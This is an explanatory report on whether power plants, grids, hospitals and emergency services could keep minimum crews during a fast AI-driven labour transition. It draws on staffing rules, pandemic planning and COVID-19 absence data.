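# Keeping essential services staffed through a rapid AI-driven economic transition

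## The staffing problem in a fast AI transition

Power stations, waterworks, hospitals and emergency services need people with particular qualifications to turn up for particular shifts. Artificial intelligence (AI) may soon change which jobs exist, what they pay and how much households depend on wages. If that change takes only a few years, some staff could resign, stay at home or strike, and some potential recruits could decide not to train. Employers could not replace many of these people quickly. Economists have written a great deal about how many jobs AI might remove, but very little about whether essential services would keep enough staff in the meantime.

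### Which services are essential

Officials have defined essential services both narrowly and very widely, depending on their purpose. The narrow definition comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, whose Committee on Freedom of Association rules on complaints about union rights. A government that wants to ban a strike because the service is essential must show a "clear and imminent threat to the life, personal safety or health" of at least part of the population; economic damage alone is not enough. *Freedom of Association*, the committee's collected decisions, treats hospitals, electricity, water supply, telephones, police, fire-fighting and air traffic control as essential, but not ports, railways, fuel distribution, banking, refuse collection, food supply or teaching.

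The committee qualifies the test in two ways that matter for staffing. A service that is not essential at first, such as refuse collection, can become essential if a strike lasts long enough. And workers in an essential service whose own jobs are not essential, such as hospital gardeners, should keep the right to strike.

The wide version dates from March 2020, when American states were closing workplaces and had to decide who could still go to work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, published a list of essential workers on March 19 and revised it until August, according to its *Identifying Critical Infrastructure During COVID-19* (2020). In the memorandum sent with the May version, *Advisory Memorandum on Identification of Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers During COVID-19 Response*, the agency's director explained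 that the list was advice that states could add to or cut (Krebs, 2020). The attached guidance describes the list as "intended to be overly inclusive", and it includes restaurant cooks, coffin makers and shooting range staff as well as nurses and grid engineers.

Estimates of the number of these workers are very large. Brookings' *To protect frontline workers during and after COVID-19* counted 90 million Americans working in the industries covered, and the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2020) estimated that the list could cover up to 70% of all workers. *COVID-19 and the labour market* reports that Blau and colleagues classed 194 of 287 industry categories as essential. *World Employment and Social Outlook 2023* found that pandemic "key workers", a broader category than the ILO's strike test covers, made up 52% of the workforce across 90 countries and 34% in rich ones.

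A category that includes half the workforce does little to identify the workers a country most needs to keep. For staffing, it is more useful to stay close to the strike test and define essential services, such as power, water, hospital care and emergency response, as those whose interruption would soon endanger life, safety or health. But the committee's point about duration matters more for staffing than for strike law. Most strikes end, while a shortage that builds up through resignations can last for years, and over that time a power station needs the fuel deliveries that the committee left off its list.

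### Absence, attrition and vacancy

Absence is time away from a job that the worker still holds. The US government tracks health-related absence every month. *Increases in Health-Related Workplace Absenteeism Among Workers in Essential Critical Infrastructure Occupations* (Groenewold, Burrer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health uses a household survey to estimate how common such absence is among full-time workers who currently have a job. A nurse who resigns is no longer counted in that estimate, so a hospital can lose staff month after month while its absence rate looks normal.

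Attrition is the share of staff who leave a job for good each year. A vacancy is a post that the employer is trying to fill. Vacancies are a poor gauge of shortage when money is tight, because an employer who freezes hiring has fewer vacancies but no more staff. Whether a service runs ultimately depends on its minimum crew, the smallest number of qualified people who can operate it safely or lawfully.

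An absent worker may be back next week, but replacing one who has left takes as long as the training lag, the time between recruiting someone and that person being qualified to work unsupervised. In a hypothetical control room with 100 licensed operators, eight leave each year and eight trainees qualify each year from a two-year course. If attrition doubles to 16% and the employer doubles its intake of trainees the same day, the extra trainees will not qualify for two years, and by then the control room will be down to about 85 operators. More job applicants would not raise that number unless some of them already held the licence.

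High unemployment and a shortage of essential staff can exist at the same time. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. It does not measure what those people are qualified to do, and it leaves out everyone who has stopped looking. Labour force participation, the share of a population that has a job or is looking for one, falls when jobless people stop looking. If enough of them do, the unemployment rate falls too, even though nobody has found work.

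### Two different shocks

In a displacement shock, people who want to keep working lose their jobs because a machine takes over their work or their employer cuts the post. These displaced workers would give hospitals and utilities more applicants, which would probably help fill jobs that need little training. But a laid-off accountant cannot cover a shift in intensive care, which requires clinical training. The shock may also raise pay for electricians and mechanics elsewhere, drawing them away from the grid, or cut the tax revenue that pays public staff.

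In 2020, many American states ran their unemployment-benefit systems on COBOL, an old programming language that few people still learn because the field has regarded it as obsolete for decades. Price (2026) recounts in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that when the pandemic put 24 million people out of work, states had to bring COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep the benefits flowing. Many people were looking for work, but too few of them knew COBOL, a skill the public needed most when unemployment was at its worst.

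In a motivation shock, jobs still need doing, but people have less reason to do them. One cause could be unearned income, such as dividends or state payments, which people receive whether or not they work. Another could be a rise in obsolescence risk, which is a worker's or student's estimate of the chance that a job or skill will lose its market value in a given year. Price argues that uncertainty about timing is enough to do harm. Students will not spend years and large fees on skills that seem to have no future, and employers or governments that assume automation is close may shut down training.

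The two shocks would look different in the statistics. Displacement raises unemployment. Lost motivation shows first in lower workforce participation, more absence and emptier training courses, and it could even lower the unemployment rate. The two could also happen together. Suppose a government responds to mass displacement by paying every adult a generous income. The money would support the redundant accountant who needs it, but it could also let a grid operator a year or two from retirement quit before the next class of trainees qualifies, leaving nobody to fill the job.

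### The labour market in late 2026

Neither shock has yet arrived on a large scale. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.1% because people gave up looking for work. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 off the September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Participation was 61.8%, and 6.9 million people were looking for work, according to the official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

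Economists disagree about what this means. One analyst Rainey quotes thinks the economy is at or near full employment, with too few people left to hire. That explanation doesn't fit well with pay, which rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the stall to interest rates and inflation and does not attribute it to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) lists health care among the industries that drove job growth in October. Health care added another 17,000 jobs in November, fewer than in the months before.

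Employers attributed about 40% of layoffs in May 2026 to AI, compared with 4.5% across 2025, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. Payrolls still grew that month, so hiring elsewhere more than made up for the cuts. Employers' stated reasons are also weak evidence of cause, since "AI" may sound better to investors than falling sales. Windfall Trust also reports that prominent economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal split almost evenly on whether AI was already reducing employment.

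Layoff counts may understate displacement, however, because they leave out people whom employers never hired. Tawil (2026) recounts in *The AI Labor Debate* that Stanford researchers found in November 2025 a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among older workers, and in occupations that AI hardly touches, had not changed since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Other researchers dispute that AI has had much effect on the labour market. If the Stanford finding holds, displacement has so far fallen mostly on people near the start of their careers.

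### How fast, and how many jobs

Forecasts of how soon AI will transform work differ by decades. In April 2026 Tawil sorted the prominent views into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about ten years, the "patient" expect a gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it removes.

The alarmed and the patient disagree about both the technology and its adoption. The alarmed, among whom Tawil counts the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably within five to ten years, as investment grows and AI helps speed up its own development. The patient, such as the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, expect this to take more than ten years because limits in the present technology will slow progress. The alarmed also think employers will adopt AI with little friction, while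 the patient think unreliable output and the work of reorganising a firm will slow adoption considerably. Even if the alarmed are right about AI's capabilities, it is unclear how long a hospital or a utility would take to reorganise its work around it.

Both sides of that dispute matter for essential services. Licensing, safety rules and old equipment plausibly make these services slow to adopt AI, which favours Kapoor and Narayanan's view. But students and workers choose careers based on what they expect, and they hear forecasts long before the technology reaches the workplace. Fast progress with slow adoption could therefore be especially awkward, because people would come to see a job as doomed while the service still needs them to do it.

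The most useful source on the range of employment outcomes is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper divides the US workforce into "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of workers and are exposed to AI, and all other occupations, which are not. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can handle by 2030 and how widely employers use it. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of all tasks and employers use it for 60% of those, so it affects 30% of the economy's tasks, compared with 12% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the modest one. Because different tasks are complements in the model, cheaper cognitive work raises demand for all other work, and wages there rise.

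| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

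Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, which differ little before the end of 2027. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, and when they ran the typical answers through the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario.

Unemployment climbs in the extreme case because displaced professionals rarely move into jobs outside the cognitive occupations. Among unemployed people who found work in the past, 28% of sales and office workers made that move, compared with only 10% of managers and professionals. The model assumes that moving would become even harder if a large part of the group were looking for work at once.

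The row on other wages is the most worrying for a power station. Plant operators, whom US statistics class as production workers, and electricians both fall outside the cognitive group. In the extreme scenario, their market pay in 2030 is a third higher than it would have been without AI, so an employer tied to a fixed pay scale could lose them even while nearly one worker in eight is unemployed. The size of the increase depends on how quickly cognitive wages fall. If they adjust at once, overall unemployment is only 3.1%, but other wages are 70% above their level without AI. If they adjust very slowly, unemployment reaches 15.2% and other wages are only 21% above that level.

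The model fits hospitals badly. It classifies nurses, like engineers, as cognitive workers, whose pay falls, although much of nursing is physical work at the bedside. It puts care assistants in the other group, whose pay rises.

Two simplifications probably make the model too optimistic about staffing. It assumes that displaced workers who move into a new group earn that group's wage at once, with no retraining. It also keeps the supply of labour fixed, so nobody stops working because they have grown richer or lost faith in a career, which rules out a motivation shock. A third simplification probably makes the model too pessimistic, because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could reduce the need for manual staff.

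There is even less direct research on essential staffing. In a short commentary for the research organisation RAND, Price argues for a reserve of critical workers but does not estimate how many people might leave or how soon. The evidence has to come by analogy from pandemics, lottery wins, plant closures, missed public payrolls and old strikes, none of which involved a technology that might later do the missing person's job.

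A transition could leave a service below its minimum crew in five ways. People may no longer need the wage. They may expect the job to disappear, and so leave it or never train for it. Other employers may offer them more. The service may run out of money to pay them. Or they may strike, over their own terms of employment or over the transition itself.

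## How missing staff stop a service

Whatever the cause of a vacancy, its effect on the service depends on how close the employer already was to its minimum crew. A restaurant with nine waiters instead of ten serves slightly fewer tables. If a control room must have two licensed operators and has only one, the manager has to find a second or shut the plant. Many essential services have both kinds of work. A hospital short of nurses can close beds a few at a time, but it cannot carry out major surgery without someone to give the anaesthetic.

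### Minimum crews

Nuclear power has some of the strictest written staffing minimums. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every nuclear plant to keep a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift at all times. That rule, published in 1983, does not cover unlicensed staff. But the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing* lists further requirements for fire brigades and emergency teams, so a plant must meet several minimums at once.

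The control-room rule applies to even very brief absences. The NRC's 1995 notice *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* describes a supervisor who stepped out for about 40 seconds. At another plant, the only senior operator in the control room left to look into an equipment problem, and the room was below minimum staffing for about 22 minutes without the remaining operators realising.

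For newer reactor designs, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides how large a crew each plant needs, based on its design and workload. Crews could become smaller as a result, but the owner must still keep the approved crew until the reactor has closed permanently and its fuel has been removed, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

The transmission grid has a similar constraint. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, requires the people who run it in real time to pass a certification exam and keep up their training. An engineer from head office who isn't certified cannot take over a control desk alone.

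### Five people for one post

A post that must be staffed day and night takes 168 hours of work a week. A full-time employee on a 40-hour week is contracted for 2,080 hours a year. Subtracting 30 days of leave and public holidays and nine days of training, at eight hours each, leaves 1,768 hours, or 34 a week. Dividing 168 by 34 gives 4.9, so one post needs about five people, and a control room with two such posts needs about ten, before allowing for illness.

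If one of the five resigns, the other four must average 42 hours a week, which they can manage if the employer cancels leave and training and adds a little overtime. If a second resigns, the remaining three must average 56 hours. After a third resignation, the last two would need to work 84 hours each, which would be unlawful at a nuclear plant. Federal limits in the eCFR are 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, and the NRC also requires a 34-hour break in any nine days. The public therefore still gets a full service after two resignations but may lose it after a third.

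Even 56 hours a week is hard to sustain. When the nuclear industry's trade association asked for simpler fatigue rules, it proposed an average of 54 hours a week over a calendar quarter (Federal Register, 2011). Tired people make more mistakes, and some will probably fall ill or resign too, leaving more hours for the rest to cover.

Managers at a power reactor who hold operator licences can fill in immediately only if they already work shifts regularly. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who has worked fewer must first complete 40 hours under supervision, according to the regulation as reproduced on CustomsMobile.

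In 2020 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offered exemptions from its limits on work hours to plants that managed fatigue in other ways, according to an NRC notice. By late April, staff at six plants could work 12 hours a day for two weeks, according to the news report *New Rules for Nuclear Plant Workers*. At 84 hours a week each, two people can cover a post around the clock. In June 2026 the NRC proposed a standing exception of up to 60 days for events that force staff to stay on site, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That is longer than most storms last, but much shorter than the time it takes to train a new operator.

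According to the same news report, plants could also delay some inspections. Putting off maintenance frees staff now but leaves more work for later, and eventually the equipment has to stop. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president, faced this problem when it considered which workers should get scarce vaccine first in an influenza pandemic. Its *Prioritization of Critical Infrastructure for a Pandemic Outbreak in the United States* (2007) estimated that 37,000 core staff could keep the country's nuclear plants running for one to two months. Another 10,000 outside specialists could extend that to as much as six months.

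Refuelling American reactors required a different workforce from running them. About a quarter of the reactors shut down to refuel each spring and another quarter each autumn, with no more than about a month's leeway in the schedule. Each site then brought in about 1,500 contractors, including inspection technicians and skilled construction workers. If a pandemic kept these contractors away, the reactors already shut down could not restart, even with every control-room operator at work. The same would be true if the contractors left for better-paid construction jobs, which might happen in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where pay for manual trades rises.

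### The odds of a short week

Now give the control room 12 qualified operators for its two posts, and assume that nobody can take on more overtime. It needs ten, so it falls short in any week when three or more are absent. If each operator is absent with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of falling short is:

1 − (1 − p)¹² − 12p(1 − p)¹¹ − 66p²(1 − p)¹⁰

The three terms after the 1 are the chances that nobody, one person or two people are absent. At 5% absence, the control room falls short in about 2% of weeks. That absence rate is close to normal for a hospital, since sickness absence in England's National Health Service averaged 4.2% between 2009 and 2019, according to *Sickness absence rates in NHS England staff during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Tripling absence to 15% raises the chance of a shortfall about thirteenfold, to 26%. At 25% absence, it is 61%.

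Resignations can do as much damage even if the absence rate stays the same. The table gives the chance of having fewer than ten operators in a given week.

| Qualified operators employed | 5% absence | 15% absence | 25% absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.3% | 12% | 42% |
| 12 | 2% | 26% | 61% |
| 11 | 10% | 51% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 94% |

If two of the 12 operators leave and absence stays at 5%, the risk rises from 2% to 40%. At 15% absence, having 13 operators instead of 12 cuts the risk by more than half.

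### When everyone is away at once

The formula assumes that operators are absent independently of one another. In practice, colleagues catch the same virus, their children's school closes, or a storm blocks the road to work.

Suppose absence is 3% in nine weeks out of ten and 23% in the tenth. The average is still 5%, but the control room now falls short about 6% of the time instead of 2%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the bad weeks, when the chance is more than half. (If average absence were already very high, bunching could make short weeks rarer, because it would create some good weeks too. The bad ones would then be worse.)

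Shared causes of absence also make borrowing staff from a neighbour less reliable. Two identical control rooms with independent absences would both be short in about 0.04% of weeks. If the same bad weeks affected both, they would both be short in about 3% of weeks.

The event that keeps staff away can also increase demand for the service. The COVID-19 waves that kept NHS hospital staff at home also brought in more patients. NIAC warned that requests for emergency services might increase fivefold in an influenza pandemic.

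An AI transition would bring its own shared causes of staff shortages. A new state income would reach every operator in the same month, and a forecast that their jobs will soon disappear would reach them all on the same day. Their responses would differ, but those closest to retirement might well respond in the same way at the same time.

### From one service to the next

Services depend on each other as well as on their staff. When NIAC asked companies which outside services they needed, most sectors put electricity among their top priorities, followed by communications, fuel, transport and water. Water utilities need deliveries of treatment chemicals and power for their pumps. Ambulances and power companies' repair vehicles need fuel, and refineries and pipelines need electricity to supply it. A staff shortage in one of these services can therefore disrupt another that it depends on, which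 then disrupts the first service further.

Stored supplies can keep a service running for a while after deliveries stop. Health-care respondents said they needed water immediately but outside electricity only after 24 hours, presumably because hospitals have generators. How much longer a hospital could run would depend on how much fuel it had stored and whether a driver came to deliver more. NIAC could not say how many days of fuel, water or chemicals most businesses held, and left that question for later study. It also concluded that a clear ranking of sectors by importance might be impossible.

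Closing one service can keep another's workers at home. Teaching is not on the ILO committee's list of essential services, but a nurse with young children may be unable to work if their school closes. *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics* cites a British survey which suggested that childcare and illness together could cut health workers' attendance by 45% at the peak of an epidemic. A study in the country of Georgia estimated absence at 23%, assuming that health workers caught influenza at twice the general rate. Both figures are predictions, and a hospital that could stay open with 23% of its staff absent might have to close with 45% absent.

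*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) warned that mass labour shortages could cause failures to cascade through food, water and other basic services. One of its fallbacks is to house key workers on site. This would keep them away from infection and spare them from travelling on blocked roads, but it would not retain workers who wanted to leave the job.

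### What planners assumed

American plans for a pandemic often assume that up to 40% of staff will be absent at the peak. *U.S. Government Planning for a Pandemic* (2006), a chapter of the White House's implementation plan for pandemic influenza, says absence may reach this level in the peak weeks of a local outbreak in a severe pandemic, as staff fall ill, care for sick relatives or stay home for fear of infection. School closures and quarantine would probably add to it. Another chapter, *Institutions* (2006), advised employers to plan for about two weeks of 40% absence, with lower absence before and after. It suggested training staff to do each other's jobs and preparing contractors and retirees as cover.

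The same plan expected 20% of working adults to fall ill during a local outbreak. Even if all of them were ill in the same fortnight, sickness would explain only half of the 40%. The rest would be people well enough to work who stayed at home for other reasons. The 40% figure is therefore more relevant to a motivation shock than it first appears, but also much more of a guess. In spring 2020, absence for health reasons rose in some essential occupations, as Groenewold and colleagues reported, but it stayed far below 40%.

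At 40% absence, the control room with 12 operators would fall short in 92% of weeks. It would need 17 on the payroll just to have ten turn up on average. Few employers would pay for that many spare staff every year to prepare for two bad weeks, so planners concentrated on protecting the staff nobody could replace.

NIAC's 2007 list identified 16.9 million critical workers and put 12.4 million of them in the top tier for vaccination.

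| Sector | Top-tier workers | Share of the sector's workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, except nuclear | 50,000 | 3% |
| Transport | 100,185 | 3% |
| Water and wastewater | 608,000 | 41% |
| Nuclear | 86,000 | 49% |
| Health care | 6,999,725 | 54% |
| Emergency services | 1,997,583 | 88% |

The electricity companies' top tier included grid and power plant operators, substation technicians and the line mechanics who repair outages. These workers were highly skilled and very hard to replace, and the companies expected the power supply to become seriously less stable if 40% of them were absent. The second tier of 75,000 workers included maintenance mechanics and engineers. The same level of absence among them would limit the power supply but not stop it. Emergency services set their threshold lower, at 30% absence over several weeks.

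These thresholds were expert judgments, and the sectors counted workers differently. Water utilities reported roughly the minimum crew needed to keep the supply safe. Electricity companies used a narrower definition for their top tier, so the gap between 3% and 41% does not show that water is that much more fragile. NIAC's survey behind the list was also limited, since only 29% of the 518 recipients replied and three sectors supplied 90% of the answers. The federal government had few other ways to get this information because private companies own more than 85% of the country's critical infrastructure, according to *Influenza Pandemic* (2007), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

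### What absence models lacked in 2020

When COVID-19 arrived, the Chicago electric utility Commonwealth Edison wanted to forecast how many of its staff would be absent. Researchers at Columbia University searched more than 80 publications for usable numbers, and *Current Data Gaps in Modeling Essential Worker Absenteeism Due to COVID-19* (White, Schlegelmilch and colleagues, 2020) describes the missing data.

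In the simplest case, a worker with mild illness could return once at least ten days had passed since the first symptoms, the fever had been gone for 24 hours and other symptoms had improved. But two early studies of patients outside hospital found that symptoms lasted three weeks on average. If 20% of a crew fall ill over an eight-week outbreak, average absence is 3.6% when each is away for ten days and 7.5% when each is away for three weeks. In the control room with 12 operators, the longer absence raises the chance of a short week from under 1% to nearly 6%, even if the absences are independent.

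White and colleagues found no data on how long workers took to return to work after a hospital stay, and no proxy for it. They also found no data on absence caused by illness in the household, although the 2006 plan had counted family care among the main reasons for its 40% figure.

The effect of mental health on returning to work was another gap. In a July 2020 poll, 53% of American adults said stress over COVID-19 had harmed their mental health, up from 39% in May. White and colleagues thought this harm could lead some employees to take extended or permanent leave. A model in which every absent worker returns would then overestimate the size of the crew.

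## What absence did to essential services during COVID-19

In April 2020, with much of the United States under lockdown, 2.2% of American full-time workers were absent for health reasons, about the same as in an ordinary April. The figure comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 54,000 households. Groenewold and colleagues counted full-time workers as absent if they worked less than 35 hours in one particular week of the month because of illness, injury or another medical problem. They compared each occupation's absence rate with its average for the same month over the previous five years.

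| Occupation | Expected absence | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care, including childcare workers | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare support | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Production, including meat processing | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Transport and moving of goods | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The increases for transport workers and healthcare practitioners passed only the looser of two statistical tests. The evidence for the other three increases is stronger, and absence had at least doubled in personal care and healthcare support.

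### Why the average looked normal

Absence fell in occupations that people could do from home. Among managers it dropped from 1.6% in March to 0.9% in April, and among computer specialists from 2.0% to 1.1%. These workers were less exposed to the virus, and some could probably work at home through a mild illness. Their better attendance offset absences in care homes and meat plants.

Absences also became longer. In April 2020, 2.0 million Americans missed the entire survey week for health reasons, compared with 0.9 million a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *7.8 million workers had an illness-related work absence in January 2022* (2022). Over the same period, the number of full-time workers who missed only part of the week fell from 1.7 million to just under 1 million. That group includes people with medical appointments, many of which clinics had cancelled. A measure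 that counts a dental appointment and a week of illness as one absence each can therefore stay flat while far more shifts go uncovered.

The survey also missed some absences. Groenewold and colleagues had no data on part-time workers or on the other weeks of the month, and a national sample could easily miss a severe outbreak in one city. Interviewers recorded people in quarantine as ill, but a parent who stayed home with a healthy child did not count as absent for health reasons.

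### The Omicron wave

The highly contagious Omicron variant caused much more absence in January 2022 than the first wave had. About 7.8 million American workers, roughly one in twenty, missed some or all of the survey week for health reasons. Of these, 3.6 million did no work that week, more than three times as many as in January 2020.

In England, more than 80,000 health service staff were absent on an average day in the week to January 2, 2022, 36,000 of them because of COVID (NHS England, *NHS weekly winter operational update for the week ending 2 January 2021*, 2022; the title misprints the year). The daily average rose to over 88,500 the next week (Nuffield Trust, *Patients waiting for treatment face difficult journey as NHS recovery challenge grows*), then fell to about 77,000 the week after (NHS England, *NHS weekly winter operational update for the week ending 16 January 2022*, 2022).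 At the end of January it was still above 70,000, about 12,000 more than in early December (NHS England, *NHS weekly winter operational update for the week ending 30 January 2022*, 2022).

At the start of January, English acute hospitals had eight staff absent each day for every 100 they employed. The Nuffield Trust's *The rise, fall and rise again of NHS staff sickness absences* points out that this understates the share of shifts lost, because many of the 100 were not due to work that day, especially over the holidays. Absence also varied widely between hospitals. On January 2, COVID alone kept 10% of staff at hospitals in Sheffield and Bath off work, while two other hospital groups had no COVID absences, according to The Independent.

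Hospitals were short of beds as well as staff, so it is hard to say how much of the delay to patients was due to missing staff. Infection control had closed almost 3,000 beds in England, and over 93% of general beds were occupied by mid-January.

The share of US hospitals reporting a critical staff shortage peaked at 22% in mid-January, according to ASPE's *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Hospital and Outpatient Clinician Workforce* (2022), a federal health department report. The share was at least 40% in 12 states, according to the American Hospital Association's *Workforce Issues Remain at the Forefront of Pandemic-related Challenges for Hospitals* (2022).

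### From absence to cancelled trains and flights

Staff absences led to service cuts on the New York subway. Its operator, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), had 11% of its 67,000 staff out with COVID in the last week of December 2021. The share was higher among train crews, with 21% of the roughly 6,300 train operators and conductors off work in the first week of January, according to Bloomberg's *NYC Subway Suspension Drags On for 3 Lines as Staff Drifts Back* (2022).

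The MTA suspended the B, W and Z lines on December 30, NY1 (2021) reported, and later ran some express trains as locals. It chose services that ran alongside others, so that passengers could take a different train from the same station. All 472 stations stayed open, and the subway ran more than 90% of its normal service, according to the MTA (2022). By January 18 the share of crews out with COVID had fallen from 14% to 7%, and most of the suspended services returned the next day. The last, the W line, resumed on January 24.

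The subway could lose a fifth of its crews but less than a tenth of its service because it ran many trains and could choose which to cancel. Demand had also fallen. Weekday ridership had been above 3 million before Omicron but peaked at about 2.5 million during the surge up to mid-January. A control room with two posts has to staff both. The control room in the earlier example, which has 12 operators, would be short-staffed in nearly half of all weeks at 21% absence.

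Airlines were less able to spread absences across their operations. United Airlines had about 3,000 staff with COVID, only 4% of its workforce, according to the Washington Examiner's *United canceling flights as 3,000 employees call in sick with COVID-19*. But on one day nearly a third of its staff at Newark, one of its main hubs, called in sick. Spare crews in other cities were little help there, and United cut its schedule. Winter storms contributed to the disruption across the industry, which FlightGlobal reported had lasted four weeks by mid-January. Southwest Airlines saw no need for further cuts, according to the Press Herald. It had already reduced its schedule in late 2021 after an earlier breakdown, which may have left it with more spare crews.

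### Fear and quarantine

Before 2020, pandemic planners expected as many people to miss work for other reasons as for their own illness. It is hard to tell whether this happened, because few employers recorded the reasons for absence in enough detail.

Some of the best records come from 40 public university hospitals in Brazil. *Impact of COVID-19 on the mental health of public university hospital workers* (Barros-Areal, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2022) compared absence among 32,691 workers from March to July 2019 with absence among the same workers in those months of 2020. The hospitals sent a third of them home at least once for suspected or confirmed COVID. But the average episode lasted only six working days, and the total came to about four days per worker over the five months.

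Fewer hospital staff switched to remote work than were absent with suspected or confirmed COVID, but the remote workers were away from the hospital for much longer. A fifth of the workforce worked remotely at some point, either because COVID would be especially dangerous for them or because their job did not require them on site. They spent 349,000 days working remotely, compared with 128,000 days lost to COVID absences. Remote staff were still working, but nurses at home could not do physical tasks such as turning patients.

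Hospital workers' absence for reasons other than COVID infection rose at the start of the pandemic and then fell below its 2019 level. Over the whole five months, 44% of the workers took some leave of this kind, down from 51% the year before. Barros-Areal and colleagues suggest that panic about an unknown disease may explain the early rise. They cite a similar pattern among military firefighters in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, whose sick leave increased in February and March 2020 and dropped sharply from April.

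Mental illness was the exception. The share of workers who took leave for it rose from 2.5% to 3.4%, and their average absence lengthened from 19 days to 23. The numbers are small, but staff who kept turning up under strain may sometimes have needed longer absences later. The records cover only people who worked for the hospitals in both years, so they omit anyone who resigned out of fear.

### Childcare

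When governments closed schools in March 2020, health workers with young children needed childcare. In *Impact of school closures for COVID-19 on the US health-care workforce*, Bayham and Fenichel (2020) estimated how many would have nobody at home to provide it. Using Current Population Survey records from January 2018 to January 2020, they found that 28.8% of American health workers had a child aged three to 12. After excluding households with a non-working adult or a sibling aged 13 or older, they estimated that 15.0% of health workers would still need childcare.

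The share was 15.0% for registered nurses and 22.3% for nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and do some of the work of doctors. It was lower for nursing and home-care aides, at 12.8%. But nearly 15% of aides were single parents, for whom a closure could be especially hard.

Bayham and Fenichel also asked when closing schools would cause more deaths than it prevented. They assumed that closures would prevent 15% of infections and that 2% of infected people would die if schools stayed open. Closures would then increase total deaths if losing 15% of health workers raised the death rate above about 2.35% (2% ÷ 0.85). Nobody knew how much the loss of staff would raise the death rate, so the calculation could not settle whether schools should close.

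The 15% is an estimate of childcare need, not a count of absent staff. It overstates need by leaving out grandparents, neighbours and friends who could help, but understates it by assuming that nurseries for children under three stay open. Another simulation, *Projected geographic disparities in healthcare worker absenteeism from COVID-19 school closures*, put unmet need lower, at 7.4% to 8.7% of health workers' households. Before the pandemic, *Economic Cost and Health Care Workforce Effects of School Closures* (Lempel, Epstein and Hammond, 2009) estimated that closures could remove between 6% and 19% of key health staff.

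Recorded childcare absence was far lower, at least once schools had reopened. In January 2022, 72,000 Americans in all occupations missed a full week of work because of childcare problems, compared with 3.6 million for health reasons, according to official figures reproduced on the personal blog jakehasablog (2022). The childcare figure excludes people who missed only part of the week or whose main reason was something else. A different government survey found that around that time 8.75 million people were not working because they had COVID symptoms or were caring for someone who did, but it did not separate the two groups (Richmond Fed, 2022). The April 2020 data on health-related absence cannot test Bayham and Fenichel's estimate either, because they exclude parents at home with healthy children.

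### How services kept going

Hospitals gained the most staff time by postponing work that could wait. In spring 2020, many American hospitals suspended non-urgent procedures, which freed beds and some nurses for COVID patients. But the hospitals also lost much of their income, and many sent staff home. ASPE reports that in May 2020, about 15% of hospital workers said they had been unable to work at some point in the previous four weeks because their employer had closed or lost business.

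Other hospitals were short of staff at the same time. Of the 2,349 hospitals that reported on staffing between April and July 2020, 29% had an immediate shortage at some point, most often of nurses or respiratory therapists, according to *Hospital capacities and shortages of healthcare resources among US hospitals*. As with the COBOL programmers, spare workers did not fill the gaps, because they had the wrong skills or were in the wrong place.

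Hospitals still had to carry out the operations they had postponed. By January 2022 the waiting list for planned treatment in England had reached 6 million, although the list was already long when COVID began and not all of the increase was due to staffing.

Intensive care units could not postpone their work, so they assigned more patients to each nurse. *The impact of intensive care strain on patients' outcomes* collected data from 204 units in several countries. In the 2020 surge, these units had a third more beds than usual, and the typical number of patients per nurse rose from 1.9 to 2.3. If the extra beds were as full as the old ones, the units would have needed only about 10% more nurses at this higher ratio. Many units also brought in nurses with no intensive care training. Under these conditions, patients did not necessarily receive the same care as before.

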